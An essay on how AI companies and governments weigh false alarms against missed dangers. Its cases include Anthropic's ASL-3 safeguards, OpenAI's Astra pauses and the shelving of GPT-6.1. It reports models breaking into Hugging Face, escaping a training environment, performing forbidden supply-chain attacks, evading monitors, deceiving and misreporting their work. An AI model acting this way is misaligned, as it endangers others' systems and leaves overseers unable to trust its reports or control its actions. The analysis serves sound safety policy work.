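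To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose that ten people a year would try to build a weapon with a model's help, and that one in 1,000 of them would succeed because of it. The result is 0.01 successful attacks a year. If each estimate could be five times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.0004 to 0.25. In its report, Anthropic lists the number of potential attackers and how long they would need access to the model among its remaining uncertainties. Developers can test whether a model can do certain laboratory planning tasks without estimating the number of attackers or their chance of success.

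The drawback is that a capability threshold hides the judgement about how much risk is acceptable. If the number of would-be attackers rose tenfold, the risk would rise about tenfold, but the threshold would not change. Companies also still have to judge risk. OpenAI, for example, must decide when its safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the danger, a phrase that contains no number.

### The biological safeguards of 2025

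In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and theft, without having determined that the model needed them. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tasks used as proxies for weapons work, and some outside testers said it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested before. The tests did not establish whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for requiring ASL-3. Claude Sonnet 4, another new model, improved less and stayed well below that threshold.

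Anthropic's policy allowed for this. Anthropic explained at the time that it must apply the higher standard if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. This puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is safe, which makes sense if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. But a developer could say "we cannot rule it out" about a 0.5 percent chance or a 40 percent chance, and in the running example those two forecasts lead to opposite decisions.

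The precaution also had fairly small drawbacks and was fairly easy to reverse. It consisted mainly of classifiers, which are language models that screen requests and replies. At first they blocked only a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic expected them to stop some legitimate requests and to add moderately to its computing costs. It offered exemptions to customers it had vetted, and said that it might remove the protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold. It started early partly because it expected the first version to have faults and wanted time to fix them. Acting on a false alarm can therefore give a developer useful practice, a benefit that the simple comparison of two errors leaves out.

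OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use other software for its user. OpenAI rates a system as High capability if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated the system as High anyway. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) said that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The safeguards included training the system to refuse dangerous requests and sending suspicious ones to experts for review. OpenAI later said that it also lacked definitive evidence about its GPT-5 reasoning model, and treated that model as High too.

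Outsiders could not fully check what OpenAI had done. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the launch, objects that the company did not say whether it had put its own security standard for High models in place, and that no outsider could have disproved such a claim. This matters when weighing the two errors because a safeguard that does not work is as burdensome as one that does.

The best later evidence on the danger itself comes from a randomized laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Some could use language models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. About four people with AI help completed the whole series (5.2 percent), compared with about five of the others (6.6 percent). Pooling the individual tasks, Hong and colleagues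 estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Neither result settles whether the safeguards were necessary. Even if AI help had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial the size of the first would have detected the difference only about a quarter of the time. The interval for the second result includes the possibility that AI help made novices worse. If the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 15 percent chance that the models were no help and a 13 percent chance that they at least doubled the success rate. In the running case, a 13 percent chance of danger would easily justify safeguards. But nobody knows whether doubling a novice's success at single laboratory tasks would make a model dangerous, since a weapon requires many further steps.

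### GPT-6 Astra

In its next major case, OpenAI again could not rule out a capability at first, but it reached a firmer result. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level. A model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. The evidence was a few days of internal tests and the opinions of experts.

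OpenAI feared missing two dangers. Criminals might use the model after its release, or the model itself might attack other systems without permission, which could happen during training. The second danger had a precedent, because other OpenAI models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. If OpenAI had waited for a firm result, it would have kept running Astra inside the company under the old controls.

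The company therefore stopped any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and was still holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI also extended its automatic monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the report is a false alarm. Like Anthropic's rule, this puts the burden of proof on those who claim there is no danger.

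OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. This is one of the few published estimates of how much computing power an AI safeguard uses. OpenAI's delay of its Astra model may have been the first public case of a leading company delaying a model specifically because of cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

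The suspicion about Astra's ability was confirmed on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra scored perfectly on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. These results do not show how much harm the model would have done without the August measures, and a single confirmed case cannot establish how often such suspicions will be right.

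OpenAI released Astra two days later but restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that this could include work unrelated to cybersecurity, and that a flagged task stops if a customer is using the model through OpenAI's programming interface. Customers therefore bore some of the burden of false alarms, though they had no say in where OpenAI set the threshold.

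Forecasts of how Astra would behave were much less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Astra before release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the institute measured how often models carried out a forbidden supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people use.

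| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to break into surrounding systems instead of doing the task | OpenAI | 56% | 0% |
| Completed a forbidden supply-chain attack in a simulation | AI Security Institute | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The two tests gave opposite results, though both left out OpenAI's usual safeguards. OpenAI based its test on the Hugging Face break-in, a failure it already knew about and had been working to prevent. A model can improve on a known fault while getting worse on one that its developer has not tested. The institute's figure counts completed attacks, so greater capability could have raised it even without a stronger tendency to attack. But Astra sometimes continued after being told that unlisted targets were off limits, and sometimes after reasoning that the action was outside its permitted scope. The institute cautioned that some of the behaviour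 might reflect the model's awareness that it was in a simulation.

OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal wrongdoing in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to try. A clean monitoring record therefore gives less reassurance about Astra than about Sol.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

Later that month, OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October, because of its behaviour. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks users had authorised. It was also less likely to give up on difficult work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the balance between persistence and staying within limits as difficult to find,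 according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. A model that asks permission too often is less useful, while one that asks too seldom may do something irreversible.

OpenAI cancelled the release, kept the underlying model for future versions and began looking for the cause. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Compared with an October release, this was a delay of two and a half to seven weeks.

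The benefit of the delay is less clear. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which reports that GPT-6.2 performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, GPT-6.2 was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and poor reporting was one of the faults that had led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading monitors in some tests. Because these comparisons are with GPT-6, they do not show how much OpenAI improved on GPT-6.1. There will also be no record of the harm GPT-6.1 would have done, because customers never used it.

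A pause in training at about the same time is easier to assess. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model got through a gap in the restrictions on its training environment and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. If this alarm was of the most serious kind, staff took about five times the 30 minutes set in OpenAI's August procedure. Planners who rely on catching a danger in time should therefore measure how quickly people respond as well as how quickly monitors detect it.

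OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It set AI agents to attack its own research environment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and decided to train its leading models without internet access. These weaknesses were the danger the company had feared, so finding them is direct evidence that the pause was worthwhile.

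### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In 2025 Anthropic was committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish plans for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models.

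One reason Anthropic gave was that if a careful developer stops and others do not, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Another was that the thresholds had turned out more ambiguous than the company expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high.

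Competition justifies a higher threshold for pausing, and the threshold should rise with the share of the harm that rivals would cause anyway. But unless rivals would cause nearly all of it, a developer that is behind should still pause if the forecast is alarming enough. Also, if several companies are level and each will pause only when it has a lead, none of them will pause, however dangerous their models become.

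Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the policy, raised a different objection in *Time* magazine. He feared that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Ambiguous thresholds are a better reason to improve the tests or widen the safety margin than to give up the commitment, because Anthropic's earlier rule already covered models whose status was unclear.

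OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. By the end of September, according to Rai, the heads of both companies had called for slower development across the industry. This is consistent with the argument from competition, since no company loses its place if they all slow down.

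### The evidence dilemma for governments

Governments can impose such a slowdown, but they act more slowly than companies and their mistakes affect a whole industry. The evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is hard to avoid because AI systems change faster than researchers can study them. For example, by the time the results of Hong and colleagues' trial appeared in February 2026, companies had replaced the models it tested.

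The case for early rules rests largely on how long laws take. Suppose a law takes two years to go from first draft to enforcement. At the middle of METR's three growth rates, a doubling every 131 days, models' time horizons would grow 48-fold in that time. To have protection in place by the time models reached a given time horizon, a legislature would have to start drafting when they were at about 2 percent of it, or 8 percent at the slowest growth rate. Strong evidence of a danger is unlikely to exist that early.

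California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It does not require them to prove that a model is safe before they release it.

Opponents of early rules argue that legislators who act on weak evidence may guard against the wrong danger, and that their rules will be hard to repeal. Compliance also costs small companies proportionately more, which can protect the largest developers from competition. President Trump took this side in a December 2025 executive order, which calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with it. According to the order, fifty different sets of state rules would make compliance harder,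 especially for start-ups.

These objections are strongest against rules that are burdensome and hard to reverse, such as an indefinite ban, and weaker against a duty to disclose. Disclosure does relatively little harm if the danger proves unreal, and it produces some of the evidence that opponents say is missing. Waiting is useful only if it brings information, and without disclosure or government testing, much of that information would stay inside the companies. But disclosure does not stop a dangerous release, so it cannot replace stronger rules if the danger is already close.

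Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that Florida's attorney general petitioned a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Such an order would restrict the company far more than California's law does. The petition did not rest on forecasts alone, because it followed months of incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

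### Judging precautions afterwards

A year without an attack does little to settle whether a safeguard was worthwhile. Supporters can say the safeguard prevented an attack, and critics can say it was a waste because there was never any danger.

Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model without safeguards has a 50 percent chance of causing a visible incident within a year. The table gives the probability that the model is dangerous if a year passes with no incident.

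| Safeguards | Probability of danger after a quiet year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| Prevent 80% of incidents | 1.8% |
| Prevent all incidents | 2.0% |

People learn less from the absence of harm when safeguards are better. A fair judgement therefore needs other evidence, and companies have to start collecting most of it before they act.

Developers and governments should first write down a rough range for the probability of danger, the cost they assume for each error, and what finding would lead them to lift the safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their precautions without giving a probability of harm, so others cannot work out what cost ratio would have justified the decisions or check the companies' forecasts against later results. A written forecast also lets others judge a decision by what its makers knew at the time.

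The harm from false alarms is the easiest part to measure. A company can count the requests its safeguards block, have people review a sample to see how many were legitimate, and record the computing power and time the safeguards use. Anthropic said its monitoring would let it estimate the share of false alarms, and OpenAI has published its 20 percent figure for monitoring.

Estimating what the safeguards prevented is harder. Researchers could run a sample of the blocked requests on an unprotected copy of the model in a secure setting, and ask experts how far the answers would have advanced an attack. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI ran a similar test of whether the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, and concluded that they would have. Testing blocked requests misses people whom the safeguards deterred from trying. Records from models released without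 the extra protections, such as Claude Sonnet 4, would provide a comparison, although attackers may prefer the stronger model.

Larger trials would also help. Researchers would need about 640 participants, roughly four times as many as in the original trial, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of Hong and colleagues' 6.6 percent completion rate. They would also have to finish the trial before the models were out of date, or repeat a shorter version with each generation of models.

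Companies cannot publish some of these records, because a list of blocked requests and the answers to them could help an attacker, but they could show the records to an outside reviewer. Anthropic (2025) took this approach with a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, publishing METR's review alongside a redacted version of the report. A similar review of the ASL-3 safeguards could examine what they blocked, how often they were wrong, and whether Anthropic still has reason to keep them.
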